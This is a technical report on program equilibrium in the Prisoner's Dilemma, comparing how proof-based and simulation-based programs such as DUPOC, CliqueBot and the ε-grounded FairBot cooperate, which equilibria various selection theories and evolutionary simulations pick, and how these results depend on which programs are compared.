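Hofbauer describes a different mechanism that doesn't rely on players making mistakes. Players are spread out in space, interact with their neighbours and move at random. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant strategy spreads outwards like a wave once it fills a large enough region. With two different populations, however, the direction of the wave can depend on which population adapts faster.

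Suppose reading lowers payoffs by 0.3 in one population and by 1.6 in the other. The reductions add up to less than 2, so cooperation risk-dominates, and the populations' thresholds for cooperating are 0.15 and 0.8 respectively. If one population adapts much more slowly than the other, Hofbauer's formula implies that cooperation spreads when the slow population's threshold is below 1 − 3q² + 2q³, where q is the fast population's threshold. If the population with the 0.15 threshold is slow, this limit is about 0.10, so defection spreads. If the population with the 0.8 threshold is slow, the limit is about 0.94, so cooperation spreads.

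### When there are more than two programs

Adding a third program can change how many mistakes it takes to leave an equilibrium, even if nobody would use that program in the long run. Suppose players choose between the ε-grounded FairBot and DefectBot, with ε = 0.45. Cooperation is stable because 59 per cent of the population must make mistakes to leave it, compared with 41 per cent to leave defection.

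The stable equilibrium changes if agents can also choose CooperateBot. In a population of FairBots with a share q of CooperateBots, both programs earn 2, while DefectBot earns 3q + 3ε(1 − q). DefectBot does better once q is above (2 − 3ε)/(3 − 3ε), which is 39 per cent at ε = 0.45. It takes fewer mistaken choices of CooperateBot than of DefectBot to make defection attractive. Leaving defection still takes mistakes by 41 per cent of agents, so defection is now the stable equilibrium.

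This calculation assumes that agents choose the FairBot whenever it ties with CooperateBot. Under that assumption, cooperation is stable only if ε is below 4/9, although it risk-dominates defection for ε up to 1/2.

The result also depends on how players revise their choices. Avrachenkov and Singh cite a model by Fudenberg and colleagues in which only one player revises at a time and the risk-dominant equilibrium need not be stable. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents in Mohammadi and colleagues' model also revise one at a time.

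Avrachenkov and Singh's own model lets a group of players switch together whenever every member gains. Two DefectBot users can then move to CliqueBot without a mistake, but no group gains by leaving mutual cooperation. In symmetric two-by-two coordination games, their model selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium, so it selects CliqueBot even when the reading cost is between 1 and 2. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the same process never settles. Two defectors agree to cooperate, one of them defects, the other follows, and the cycle repeats. CliqueBot ends the cycle because a player no longer gains by being the only one to leave mutual cooperation.

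### Attitudes to risk

The models above assume that agents maximize average payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues instead suppose that agents value an uncertain payoff X at

(1/β) × ln E[exp(βX)],

where E is the average over possible opponents. Agents with a positive β are risk-seeking, those with a negative β are risk-averse, and the formula approaches the ordinary average as β approaches 0. For example, an agent with β = −1 values an even chance of 2 or 0 at about 0.57, while one with β = 1 values it at about 1.43.

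These two numbers are also the reading costs at which the selected equilibrium changes. An agent who expects to meet CliqueBot half the time has an even chance of getting 2 − c or −c. In a large population, CliqueBot is therefore stable up to a reading cost of 0.57 if β = −1 and 1.43 if β = 1, compared with 1 for risk-neutral agents.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove this pattern for every symmetric two-by-two coordination game in which one equilibrium has higher payoffs and the other has the better worst case. The population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium above some critical β, and the one with the better worst case below it. If the same equilibrium is better on both counts, attitudes to risk make no difference. These results hold whether all mistakes are equally likely or mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, although the critical β may differ.

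In one of their examples, players get 4 each if both choose the first action and 3 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 2. The second action is risk-dominant, but when all mistakes are equally likely, a β above about 0.28 is enough to select the first. The proofs require a large enough population, and the required size may grow without limit as β approaches its critical value.

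### Populations of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues simulated the replicator dynamics for the library of eight programs used in the tracing calculation. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every combination of shares equally likely, and followed each until it settled. All 1,000 reached full cooperation rather than the group of equilibria in which everyone defects or the partly cooperative equilibrium with an expected payoff of 3/2. They estimate with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.6 per cent of all starting populations would end in full cooperation.

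If all eight programs start with equal shares, the population's average payoff, calculated from the outcome table, is 33/32. At first, DUPOC earns 27/32 more than that and grows fastest, while DefectBot earns 9/32 less and shrinks. CooperateBot also starts below average, but it survived in 962 of the runs because it loses nothing once the programs that exploit it have died out.

| Programs that survived | Runs out of 1,000 |
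|---|---|
| DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DUPOC alone | 8 |
| DUPOC and CooperateBot | 7 |

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulation with other libraries. Removing CupodBot changed nothing. Adding two "trolls", which each cooperate with every program except one, reduced the share of runs reaching full cooperation to 97.5 per cent. One of the trolls defects against DUPOC but cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. Adding two further proof-based programs brought the share back to 100 per cent.

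In the original library, the share was 95.9 per cent under the opposite assumption about the two unproved outcomes. The other 41 populations were still defecting after 10⁹ units of time, as were 23 of the 25 that failed to reach full cooperation in the library with trolls.

These populations had probably not settled on defection permanently. When DUPOC is rare among DefectBots and OBots, it earns a positive payoff only against copies of itself, so it grows as slowly as a rare CliqueBot. It can remain rare for 10⁹ units of time only if its share has fallen below about one in two billion. It will still recover eventually in the equations, but in a real population of a million it would have died out, and cooperation could return only if someone reintroduced DUPOC.

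### Drift among cooperative programs

DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot always cooperate with one another, so each earns 2 whatever their shares of the population. The shares therefore stay fixed in the replicator equations, but in a finite population they can change by chance, which is called neutral drift. This drift changes how well the population is protected against exploiters, even though payoffs stay the same.

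In the outcome table, DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against TitForTatBot or DUPOC, so it can invade once CooperateBot makes up more than two thirds of the population. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot and 3 against TitForTatBot, so it can invade once twice CooperateBot's share plus three times TitForTatBot's exceeds 2. No program in the library can invade while DUPOC makes up at least a third of the population, but at least one always can if DUPOC's share falls below 1/9.

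An invasion by DefectBot need not be permanent. CooperateBot loses 1 whenever it meets DefectBot and DUPOC loses nothing, so DUPOC becomes more common relative to CooperateBot as DefectBot spreads. DUPOC can then spread among the DefectBots. This recovery is impossible if drift has already eliminated DUPOC.

Drift is more damaging to the ε-grounded FairBot. Suppose agents choose at random between FairBot and CooperateBot when the two earn the same payoff. The population can then drift towards CooperateBot until DefectBot earns a higher payoff, and cooperation collapses without any mistakes. The population needs mistakes to leave defection, because a lone FairBot loses ε against DefectBot. Defection is therefore the only stochastically stable equilibrium, however small ε is.

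The collapse may take a long time in a large population. If tied agents toss a fair coin, CooperateBot's share stays near one half, but at ε = 0.1 it has to reach 63 per cent before DefectBot earns a higher payoff. When ε is above 1/3, DefectBot already earns more when CooperateBot's share is one half.

CliqueBot prevents this kind of drift because CooperateBot earns −1 against it. PrudentBot also defects against CooperateBot, but it cooperates with DUPOC. DUPOC can therefore replace PrudentBot by drift, and CooperateBot can then spread among the DUPOCs.

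### Programs with partial information

A program may have some information about its opponent without being able to read the opponent's full text. In a second set of experiments, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a list of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing, with the most weight on programs similar to the actual opponent. One version measured similarity by behaviour and the other by source code structure.

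They varied two quantities, transparency and caution. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At 0, the players are in the base game, and at 1, each program knows which program it faces. Caution is the probability a program must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates. The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

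| Caution | Transparency needed, similarity of behaviour | Transparency needed, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution of 0.8, for example, every equilibrium based on similarity of behaviour led to mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At each level of caution in the table, no population cooperated fully below the threshold transparency and all did at or above it, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium there.

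Below the threshold, nearly all populations settled on defection. In three narrow ranges of transparency, they instead cycled among CupodBot, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, with mutual cooperation about 20 per cent of the time. The single threshold depends on the assumption about the unproved outcomes. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency.

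### Programs that have to copy themselves

The replicator dynamics takes the available programs as given and assumes that payoffs determine how fast they multiply. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) dropped both assumptions in *Tapes Together Strong*. They started with 16,384 strings of 32 random bytes, which a simulated processor ran as machine code. In each round the strings met in pairs and could read and overwrite each other. No instruction made a program reproduce, so a program had to evolve code that copied itself over its partner.

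Every instruction cost one unit of energy, and programs with more energy ran faster. An instruction called STEAL took energy from the partner but wasted a fifth of it. If one program stole 10 units, it gained 8 and its partner lost 10. If both stole 10, each lost 2. Stealing was therefore the dominant choice, but both programs did worse when both stole than when neither did, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

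Programs that could copy themselves emerged, and stealing remained rare even though partners met at random and programs could not remember earlier meetings. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the energy that stealing destroys. Thieves run short of energy before they finish copying themselves, while other programs build up reserves and run faster. But this waste does not fully explain the result, because the proportion of thieves stayed between about 17 and 21 per cent as the share of stolen energy they kept varied from 25 to 95 per cent.

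A simpler model isolated the role of reproduction. Its agents always cooperated or always defected, and accumulated energy determined which member of a pair reproduced. Defectors took over when energies were compared after the two had interacted, while cooperators took over when they were compared beforehand. When the timing of the comparison could evolve too, cooperation took over as long as mutual defection did not increase the agents' energy.

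Cooperation in these experiments means only that a program doesn't steal, and even programs that don't steal reproduce by overwriting their partners. Unlike cooperation between CliqueBots or DUPOCs, it doesn't depend on checking that the other program will cooperate. The experiments bear more directly on the assumption that a higher payoff always leads to faster reproduction, since the simpler model reversed the outcome without changing any payoff.

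The result also depended on how the environment distributed energy. When some locations supplied much more energy than others, populations with random pairings degenerated into simple programs with little energy. Populations in which programs met only their neighbours kept their energy and evolved more complex code.

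## The case that compatible programs leave little to select

The selection criteria often favour mutual cooperation, but they tend to leave open which cooperative program a player should submit. That choice matters less if the programs that sensible people write cooperate with each other. One player could then submit DUPOC and the other the ε-grounded FairBot, without agreeing beforehand, and both would earn 2.

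In the Prisoner's Dilemma, four well-known programs are compatible in this way, but CliqueBot is not. Risk dominance compares programs two at a time, so it doesn't account for the advantage of compatibility. The argument is weaker in other games, where programs that simulate each other may need a shared source of random numbers to cooperate.

### Four programs that cooperate with each other

The four programs are DUPOC, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", in 2022. DUPOC looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates, while CIMCIC looks for a proof of the weaker claim that if CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent does too. CIMCIC cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

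CIMCIC is unexploitable, because it cooperates only after proving that if it cooperates, the opponent will too. It also cooperates with a copy of itself. Both halves of the conditional are then the same statement, so the proof is trivial and, unlike DUPOC's, doesn't need Löb's theorem.

In 2022, Oesterheld proved that any two of these four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3. Pairs that cooperate are in equilibrium because no program can earn more than 2 against any of the four.

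PrudentBot needs a small change for the theorem to hold. The original version rejects the ε-grounded FairBot because that program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version accepts an opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if θ ≤ 1 − ε.

### Why DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate

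DUPOC searches for proofs and the ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent, so it is not obvious that they would cooperate. Oesterheld's proof that they do uses Löb's theorem again. Let A be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with the FairBot, and B the statement that the FairBot cooperates with DUPOC.

1. DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof that the FairBot does. So if B is provable, A is true.
2. The FairBot either cooperates without looking or copies DUPOC's move. So if A is true, B is true.
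3. Together, these imply that if B is provable, B is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves B itself. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, and the FairBot cooperates too.

Oesterheld explains the result by noting that playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy. The match also involves at most one simulation, because DUPOC doesn't run the FairBot, so it avoids the long chains of simulations that two FairBots can produce.

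Peano arithmetic deals with definite statements, so Oesterheld handles the FairBot's random choice by treating a randomizing program as a deterministic one that receives a random string of bits. If ε is 1/8, for example, the FairBot cooperates without looking when the first three bits are all 0. The proof then has only two cases to check, and the FairBot cooperates in both.

The other matches involving the FairBot are no harder. CIMCIC can prove directly from the FairBot's code that if it cooperates, the FairBot will too. PrudentBot first checks how the FairBot treats DefectBot, and then the argument is the same as for DUPOC.

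Programs of the same type can also cooperate when they aren't identical. Two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate even if their values of ε differ. Barasz and colleagues show that two DUPOCs can cooperate when they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different formal systems. The systems can even contradict each other, provided they share enough basic logic for the Löbian argument. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld adds that versions with a limit on proof length don't need the same limit to cooperate, as long as both limits are high enough.

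### What compatibility is worth

CliqueBot is incompatible with all four programs. It defects against them, the three proof-based programs defect in return, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

The table shows the payoffs when PrudentBot's threshold is low enough. The last column shows the average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to submit any of the five programs. These figures and the comparisons that follow are this report's own calculations.

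| Program submitted | Against DUPOC, CIMCIC or PrudentBot | Against ε-grounded FairBot | Against CliqueBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC, CIMCIC or PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8/5 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 2 | 2 | −ε | (8 − ε)/5 |
| **CliqueBot** | 0 | 3ε | 2 | (2 + 3ε)/5 |

At ε = 0.1, the averages are 1.6 for the proof-based programs, 1.58 for the FairBot and 0.46 for CliqueBot.

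Pairwise comparisons give very different results. Neither CliqueBot nor DUPOC risk-dominates the other. If players can submit only CliqueBot or the ε-grounded FairBot, a player who deviates unilaterally loses 2 + ε at the CliqueBot equilibrium and 2 − 3ε at the FairBot equilibrium. CliqueBot therefore risk-dominates the FairBot, even though its average payoff against the five programs is less than a third of the FairBot's when ε is 0.1.

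The two calculations differ because a pairwise comparison ignores every program except the two being compared. DUPOC's expected payoff is twice the probability that the opponent submits any of the four compatible programs, regardless of which is most likely. At ε = 0.1, DUPOC is a better choice than CliqueBot whenever the opponent is less than 45 per cent likely to submit CliqueBot, however the remaining probability is divided among the other four.

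The full Harsanyi–Selten theory does reflect this advantage. The chance of mistakes breaks the tie in favour of the compatible programs, as it did when PrudentBot joined CliqueBot and DUPOC, and the theory selects an equal mixture of DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot. Both players then earn 2, so it doesn't matter that the theory does not choose one of the three.

Compatibility makes an agreement on a particular text unnecessary for players who already want to cooperate and expect each other to use one of the four programs. It does not eliminate the CliqueBot equilibrium or rule out mutual defection. Two players who have agreed on a text can safely submit it, and neither can gain by switching to DUPOC. In a population of only CliqueBot and DUPOC, CliqueBot spreads if it starts with more than half the population.

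### Where compatibility breaks down

Some differences between programs still matter. PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot if its threshold is above 1 − ε, and the FairBot then cooperates only with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, PrudentBot earns 0.3 and the FairBot earns −0.1, the same payoffs as when DefectBot plays the FairBot.

Whoever writes PrudentBot therefore has to anticipate the ε that others will choose. A threshold of 1/3 would be enough for every ε up to 2/3 and would still exclude CooperateBot, so there is little reason to set a stricter one.

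PrudentBot can also fail to cooperate with close relatives of DUPOC. A comment on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant that cooperates if it can prove that a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. This variant is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy, yet PrudentBot defects against it. To cooperate, PrudentBot would have to prove that the variant defects against DefectBot. That would require the formal system PrudentBot uses for this test to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

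Barasz and colleagues had already suggested fixing this by having PrudentBot use a much stronger formal system for that test. This lets it cooperate with more programs without making it exploitable. But any system can still be too weak for some opponents, so people who write proof-based programs need to make roughly compatible choices about logic.

No program can be compatible with everything. Barasz and colleagues consider a broad class of proof-based programs that includes DUPOC and PrudentBot. They show that for any two programs in the class that behave differently, a third cooperates with one and defects against the other. One difficult opponent they describe is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Their argument that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice rests on a judgement about which programs people will write, not on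 a proof.

Tournaments suggest that people don't always write sensible programs. Filan recalls that many entrants in one tournament searched the opponent's code for a string that they took as a promise to cooperate. Oesterheld recalls that the winning program in an earlier tournament contained words that other programs looked for, but defected anyway. He guesses that about 30 per cent of tournament entries fundamentally don't work. So the compatibility theorem is more useful to players who expect a competent opponent than to those who might face anyone.

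The theorem also covers fewer than four independent approaches. Three of its four programs rely on similar proof searches, and all four came from researchers trying to make cooperation less brittle.

### What it means for a program to be robust

Researchers have no agreed definition of robustness for these programs, though compatibility is part of what they mean by it. Under one candidate definition, a robust program responds only to how its opponent behaves, not to how the opponent's code is written. Barasz and colleagues prove that DUPOC and PrudentBot have this property. CliqueBot lacks it because it compares program texts.

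Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how a robust program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time. Among existing programs, DUPOC always defects against such an opponent because it cannot prove that the opponent will cooperate, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates 95.5 per cent of the time.

A further original calculation shows that small faults also affect the two approaches differently. If two players submit DUPOC but one copy has a fault that makes it defect at random 5 per cent of the time, neither program can prove that the other will cooperate, so both always defect. If one of two ε-grounded FairBots has the same fault, with ε = 0.1, the faulty one cooperates about 78 per cent of the time and the other about 80 per cent.

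The FairBots' cooperation falls by much more than 5 percentage points because the fault can occur at any level of the simulation, and the programs at the levels above it copy the resulting defection. At ε = 0.01, where the chains are longer, the rates fall to about 27 and 28 per cent. A small ε makes the FairBot harder to exploit but more sensitive to faults. To define robustness formally, one would have to decide how much each matters.

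### Simulation in other games

The theorem applies only to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooper and colleagues studied what programs that simulate each other can achieve in other games. With three players, even getting the programs to stop is difficult. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, the simulations multiply faster than they end. At ε = 0.1, the probability that they ever stop is at most 1/9.

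In some games, a program can avoid this problem by simulating one other player, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this sustains cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma if ε is at most 1/3. It works because a player who sees a defection can punish everyone by defecting. In other games, a program has to know who defected first to punish the right player.

Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1.

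1. Each program finds the first number in the list that is below ε. If this is the very first number, the program chooses its move without simulating anyone.
2. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the list, with one or more numbers removed from the front.
3. Every removal brings the simulated programs closer to the number that makes them stop, so all the simulations end.
4. The program then responds to the whole sequence of simulated moves.

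The result is equivalent to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Programs can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their threat point, if ε is small enough. The players may not need an outside source of random numbers, because each could put a random number in their own program and the programs could combine these into a shared number that no single player controls.

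But the method requires more agreement than the original ε-grounded FairBot, a drawback Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan. Programs with different values of ε still stop, but they no longer behave as if they were playing a single repeated game. The programs also have to punish opponents for using private random numbers, which someone writing an otherwise cooperative program might not expect.

Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain some good outcomes. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The others can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

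Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs simulate it separately, and each detects the defection with probability at most 3/4. Both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, independently of whether the first pirate actually defects. The first pirate gets 10.75 on average, which is more than 10. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation can't sustain full cooperation here, as long as they don't deliberately run forever to punish each other.

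The Prisoner's Dilemma used here avoids this difficulty because each player's move has a fixed effect on both payoffs, whatever the other does. In such games, only the frequency of punishments and defections matters, not whether they coincide. Cooper and colleagues show that simulation without shared random numbers can then sustain any payoffs that exceed the threat points and that the players can reach by randomizing independently.

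Even some two-player games need specially designed programs. In one, player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2. If player 1 sends them, they become 6 dollars, and player 2 can keep all 6 or return 4. Both players would rather have player 1 send the money and player 2 return 4 than have player 1 keep it.

If player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns 4, player 2 can raise its average payoff from 2 to 2.25 by being greedy a quarter of the time. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having player 1's program run two independent simulations and send the money only if both return 4. Player 2 then does best to submit a program that always returns 4. This equilibrium uses a different program for each role, so players can't choose just any program from a compatible set.

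Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can sustain without shared random numbers. Proof-based programs raise a different difficulty in games with more than one good outcome. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of DUPOC and PrudentBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems, but they don't show how to solve these problems.

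## How the answer depends on which programs are compared

Every selection criterion compares the strategies on a given list, and some criteria also need a prior over that list. In a stag hunt the list is part of the game, but in a program game players can submit any program they can write. Anyone applying a criterion must therefore first choose which programs to include, and that choice can change the result. Adding five extra copies of a program that neither player should submit changes what the Harsanyi–Selten theory selects from the eight-program library. Adding a single program that cooperates only with DefectBot can make DefectBot the best reply to an equal prior.

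Merging similar programs, giving shorter ones more weight, or admitting only some kinds of program can make the answer depend less on which programs are compared, but each method adds its own assumption. Limiting what programs can observe about each other comes closest to giving a unique answer, though only about payoffs. The arithmetic below is original where no source is named.

### An infinite set with no uniform prior

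No prior can give every program the same probability, because there are infinitely many programs and the probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of one. Limiting program length makes the list finite, but many programs on it do the same thing, because adding comments or unused lines doesn't change what a program does. The number of these duplicates depends on the programming language and the length limit.

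Duclaux and colleagues use a uniform prior over their library when they measure transparency. They justify it by a principle of indifference, which applies when nothing favours one program over another, and warn that it may be inappropriate if some programs are known to be more common. This prior changes with every program added, even a strictly dominated one. The equilibria are less sensitive to the choice of library. Adding a strictly dominated program never changes them, and in all four libraries they tried, with seven to twelve programs, the equilibria fell into three groups whose probabilities of mutual cooperation were the same in every library.

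Adding players, like adding programs, can change which equilibrium a theory selects. Van Damme reports a theorem by Norde and colleagues that any Nash equilibrium of a game can be the only equilibrium of some larger game. The larger game reduces to the original when the extra players are committed to their equilibrium strategies. A theory that selects one equilibrium in every game must therefore sometimes change its answer when a game becomes part of a larger one.

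### Extra copies of one program

DUPOC was the best reply to a uniform prior over the eight programs. Its lead depends on how much weight the prior gives to OBot, which cooperates only with CooperateBot.

CooperateBot earns 2 against OBot, and DUPOC earns 0. Against the other seven programs, CooperateBot earns a total of 5 and DUPOC earns 15. If OBot has probability w and the others share the rest equally, CooperateBot's expected payoff is 2w + 5(1 − w)/7 and DUPOC's is 15(1 − w)/7. CooperateBot is the better reply when w is above 5/12. Adding five copies of OBot to the list is enough, because six of the thirteen programs are then OBots.

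If both players always use the same strategy as each other, the tracing path from this new prior runs as follows.

1. Both players start with CooperateBot.
2. At t = 11/24, DefectBot becomes equally good, because it earns 3 against CooperateBot. The players begin to mix the two, and DefectBot's probability rises to 2/11. At that point DUPOC is as good as either.
3. As t rises further, DUPOC's probability grows and DefectBot's falls to zero. The path ends with each player submitting CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DUPOC with probability 1/3.

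The full theory selects the same mixture. Because six of the thirteen possible mistakes are now OBots, CooperateBot is a slightly better reply to DUPOC than DUPOC itself, so the theory can no longer eliminate CooperateBot as inferior. Both players still earn 2, but DefectBot now also earns 2 against this mixture, and it would earn more if CooperateBot were any more common.

Van Damme gives an example in which the theory's recommended action for player 2 depends on which of player 1's strategies is copied.

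A single new program can also remove DUPOC's lead. Adding Duclaux and colleagues' troll that defects only against DUPOC ties TitForTatBot with DUPOC at an average of 5/3, and adding a second copy puts TitForTatBot ahead.

### Programs that reward DefectBot

When reading is free and players can submit only CliqueBot or DefectBot, CliqueBot weakly dominates DefectBot. Suppose they can also submit a program, here called RewardBot, that cooperates only with DefectBot's exact text. The table shows the payoff to the player who submits each row's program, and the average if the opponent is equally likely to submit each of the three programs.

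| | CliqueBot | DefectBot | RewardBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **RewardBot** | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1/3 |

RewardBot never earns more than DefectBot, so nobody has a reason to submit it. But adding RewardBot to the list means that CliqueBot no longer dominates DefectBot, and DefectBot becomes the best reply to a prior that gives each program equal probability.

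RewardBot also changes the effect of mistakes. Without it, the chance of meeting CliqueBot by mistake ruled out mutual defection. Now DefectBot earns 3 if the other player submits RewardBot by mistake, while CliqueBot earns 2 if the other player submits CliqueBot by mistake. If the two mistakes are equally likely, DefectBot does better, so mutual defection is a strict equilibrium. Tracing from an equal prior over the three programs, with these mistakes included, starts at mutual defection and stays there.

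The 1988 theory still selects cooperation. It removes RewardBot as inferior and must then compare the two remaining equilibria. Both payoff dominance and risk dominance favour CliqueBot.

The same construction works for any program P. A programmer can write an opponent that cooperates with P's exact text and defects against every other text. P earns at least 2 against this opponent, and every other program earns at most 0. Therefore, no program weakly dominates another in the set of all programs, and arguments that eliminate dominated programs work only after someone has excluded opponents of this kind.

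### Incompatible versions of CliqueBot

Barasz and colleagues compare a population of different CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". If there are n versions, and each earns 2 against its own copy and 0 against any other, the game has n equally good equilibria in which both players submit the same version.

As with CliqueBot and DUPOC, a theory that ignores the names of strategies has to treat the versions alike, so it gives each one probability 1/n. The players then choose the same version with probability 1/n, and each has an expected payoff of 2/n, which is 0.2 with ten versions and 0.02 with a hundred.

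A small reading cost can eliminate cooperation in equilibria that treat the versions alike. If reading costs c, a player who mixes equally over the n versions expects 2/n − c against another player who does the same. When this is negative, a player does better with DefectBot, and mutual defection becomes the only such equilibrium. At c = 0.1, this happens with more than 20 versions, although two players who agreed on any one version would still earn 1.9 each.

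### Merging programs that behave alike

One fix is to merge duplicate programs before forming a prior. The six OBots then count as one program with a probability of 1/8, as before, and DUPOC is again the best reply. The Harsanyi–Selten theory merges duplicates only after it has allowed for mistakes, which is too late for this fix to work.

Whether two programs are duplicates depends on which opponents are on the list. Duclaux and colleagues note that CIMCIC makes the same moves as DUPOC against all eight programs in their library, so the two would be merged on that list. They would not be duplicates if the list included the troll that defects only against DUPOC. No two programs with different source code are duplicates if the list includes all programs, because some program cooperates with one of them and no other program. Merging duplicates therefore requires a restricted list. It also can't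 help with incompatible CliqueBots, which are not duplicates because they earn different payoffs against the same opponent.

In practice, players could merge only the programs they were able to compare, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

### Weighting programs by length

An infinite set of programs can still have a prior if the probabilities are unequal. A standard method is to use a language in which no program is the beginning of another, and halve a program's probability for every extra bit of length. The probabilities then have a finite total, and copies padded with unused lines receive little weight.

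This can settle the choice among incompatible CliqueBots. If one version is shorter than the rest, it is the best reply to the prior, so the tracing path starts and ends there. Each player then earns 2 instead of 2/n. But this means dropping the theory's requirement that only the payoffs matter, because the choice now also depends on how a programmer wrote each program.

The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language where the other seven programs in the library have the same length and OBot is three bits shorter, OBot is eight times as likely as each of them. Its probability is then 8/15, which is above 5/12, so CooperateBot replaces DUPOC as the best reply.

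Weighting programs by length favours CooperateBot and DefectBot in most languages, because they ignore their input and so are short. If these two have the same length and are four bits shorter than the other six, each is 16 times as likely as any of the others. The best reply is then EBot, with an expected payoff of about 1.37, followed by DefectBot with 1.34. DUPOC earns only 1.18, because it doesn't exploit CooperateBot. Players aren't necessarily more likely to submit a program because it is short and easy to write, so weighting by length can only be justified by evidence about which programs people submit.

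### Admitting only programs that respond to behaviour

Another fix is to allow only Barasz and colleagues' class of proof-based programs, which excludes CliqueBot and RewardBot because they compare texts. The remaining programs treat copies of a program that differ only in their text the same way, so merging those copies is safe and the problem of incompatible CliqueBots disappears. The restriction assumes that players will not submit CliqueBot, even though it is an equilibrium for both to submit it.

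Infinitely many programs remain. PrudentBot alone has versions that use ever stronger formal systems and do not all behave alike, so a uniform prior is still impossible.

DefectBot can still earn more than PrudentBot, for example against a program that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent defects against it. This program cooperates with DefectBot, which earns 3. PrudentBot defects against the program because the program cooperates with DefectBot. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that PrudentBot defects, because it cannot prove that PrudentBot's proof search fails. The program therefore defects too, and PrudentBot earns 0.

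### Choosing a number instead of a program

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, restrict the players much further. In their simplest model each player chooses a number between −B and B, and player i cooperates with probability

σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θᵢ is the player's own number, θⱼ is the opponent's, and γ measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the opponent's number. A bounded range of numbers does have a uniform prior, but which prior is uniform depends on the scale, because numbers spread evenly between −B and B don't give evenly spread probabilities of cooperation.

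Todorov and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists, though it may require players to randomize, and they don't claim it is unique. They also study players who repeatedly adjust their own number in whichever direction raises their payoff. If their numbers start near zero, these players move towards cooperation when γ is above (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S), which is 1/3 for the payoffs used here.

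This threshold concerns only the initial direction of learning. Even above it, mutual cooperation need not be an equilibrium. Suppose B = 5 and γ = 0.5. If both players choose 5, they almost always cooperate and earn nearly 2 each. If one player switches to −5, that player cooperates about 8 per cent of the time while the opponent still cooperates 92 per cent of the time, so switching raises the player's payoff to about 2.70.

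### Limiting what programs observe

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), argue that full transparency can make equilibrium selection "very difficult" because it allows so many equilibria. In their alternative, each player submits a policy that observes only a single number indicating how different the two policies are.

One of their examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma used here with 1 added to every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Each player chooses a threshold, and the player's policy cooperates if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

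If both players choose a threshold of 1, their policies always cooperate and each player earns 2. A player who lowers their threshold to 0.9 also creates a gap of 0.1, so their policy cooperates 80 per cent of the time and their opponent's 90 per cent. The player who deviated then earns 1.9.

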